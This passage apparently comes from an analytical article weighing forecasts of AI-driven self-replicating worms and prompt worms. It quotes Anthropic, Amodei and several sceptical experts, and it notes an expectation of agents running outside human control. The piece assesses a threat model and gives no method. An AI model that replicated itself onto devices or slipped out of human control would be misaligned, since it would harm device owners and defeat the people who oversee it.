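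Anthropic is in effect forecasting a proof of concept for worms small enough to run on household devices, while Amodei's warning is closer to a forecast of an outbreak. If each came true on the latest date given for it, the lag would be about nine months, close to Cabir's. That is possible, but it would be among the shortest lags in the historical record.

Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that Anthropic's date was a little earlier than his own, and that the company might know more than he did. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He was describing the present and did not say how long he expected the danger to remain small. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was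 reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction, since nobody yet knows how likely it is.

ETV Bharat also quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who found the research unsurprising but noted that nobody had independently verified it. He thought people using AI to improve their attacks were the biggest current threat.

Several of these statements will be hard to score even in hindsight. Amodei said what AI could do, so a year without such a botnet would not strictly prove him wrong. According to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, Anthropic also expects a future full of agents on all kinds of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control", but gives no date.

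The October forecasts concern model-driven worms, so none of them should change an estimate for prompt worms much. The next date that bears directly on prompt worms is March 2027, when the three years that Stav Cohen and colleagues allowed run out.
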